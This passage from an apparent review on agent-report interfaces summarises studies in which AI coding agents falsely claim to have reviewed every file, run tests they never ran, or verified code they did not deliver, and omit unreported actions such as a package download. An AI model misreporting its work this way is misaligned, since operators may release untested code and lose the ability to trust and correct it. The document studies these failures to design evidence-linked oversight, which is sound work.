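The reply is right about the quantity, so a high omission score is not evidence of a bad report. But some omitted details would change the operator's next decision. In the example, the operator may not care about the second edit, but the download could be a security risk, and the false claim about the tests could lead them to release untested code. Degani and Heymann's test similarly lets a display merge states only when the difference doesn't matter for the task.

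Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, separated harmless brevity from misleading reports more directly. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

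| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 20% |
| It didn't mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| It claimed to have reviewed everything | 409 | 53% |

The agents had to report the scope of their review, so leaving out the unread files was misleading, not just brief. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews but never simply omitted the gap. Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but omitted the gap in 66%. A tool that checked only for false statements would catch few of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

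Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. The misses presumably come from the unread files, but the false claim gives the operator no reason to read them. One added line in the report, such as "nine of forty files not opened", would provide that reason.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested how well coding agents build other agents. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator with little time should check reports of success first.

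*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate of how often reports are wrong. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Because this is a share of reports, it isn't comparable with the 35.3% of claims from the failed check.

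Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. Each problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time to deal with. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so errors that nobody challenged may be of a different kind.

Commands that can't be undone, such as deleting a whole folder, are worth reporting every time. In the 5,851 sessions, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for such commands. Listing every match would add an average of one line for every five sessions.

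How much a display should show also depends on the task. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends compact displays for simple, predictable situations and more context for complex, uncertain ones. This recommendation is based on earlier literature and practitioners' feedback rather than an experiment, but it fits coding agents well. One line is enough to report a renamed variable, while a report on an intermittent fault should include what the agent ruled out.

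### Linking claims to evidence

An interface doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, because it also has the log. For the agent that claimed to have run the tests, the software could build this display from the recorded actions:

| Claim in the report | Recorded action | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read the settings file | File opened | Link to the file |
| Edited the program | File changed | Link to the changes |
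| Ran the tests | None | "No test run recorded" |
| None | Second file changed, package downloaded | "Two actions not in the report" |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. One agent in their sample reported that all tests passed, when it had only searched the test files. They also suggest marking which planned steps the agent carried out and which actions it hadn't planned.

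Several systems already make such links. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite LEDGER, which connects an agent's claims to evidence in its trace, and TRACER, which records the tool result behind each claim as the agent writes it.

A linked log can have the same fault as the valve light. If it shows only that the agent sent the command to upload its code, the operator knows what the agent tried to do but not whether the server accepted the upload. The log also has to include the result, and for an important step the software should check the server directly.

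The evidence also has to come from the version the agent delivered. In one *AgentSWE* case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output. The agent had run earlier versions, but the file it delivered differed from all of them. A link to one of those runs would have made the claim look better supported than it was. The software could prevent this by comparing the times of the last test and the last edit.

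Even a real change to the right file may not do what the agent claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that this would fix the errors. The edit was in the log, but the code discarded every instruction to the database because each one began with a comment. The user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. The agent's claim needed a link to a successful restart to support it, since a link to the edit would have confirmed only that the code had changed.

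Software can look for such gaps. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

A detector this accurate could help an operator decide what to check, but how the interface shows its results matters. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace may have made people more confident in wrong answers, and ticks based on a detector's results could do the same when the detector misses an error. It may be safer to flag only the claims that lack evidence and leave the others unmarked, though operators could come to read a missing flag as approval.
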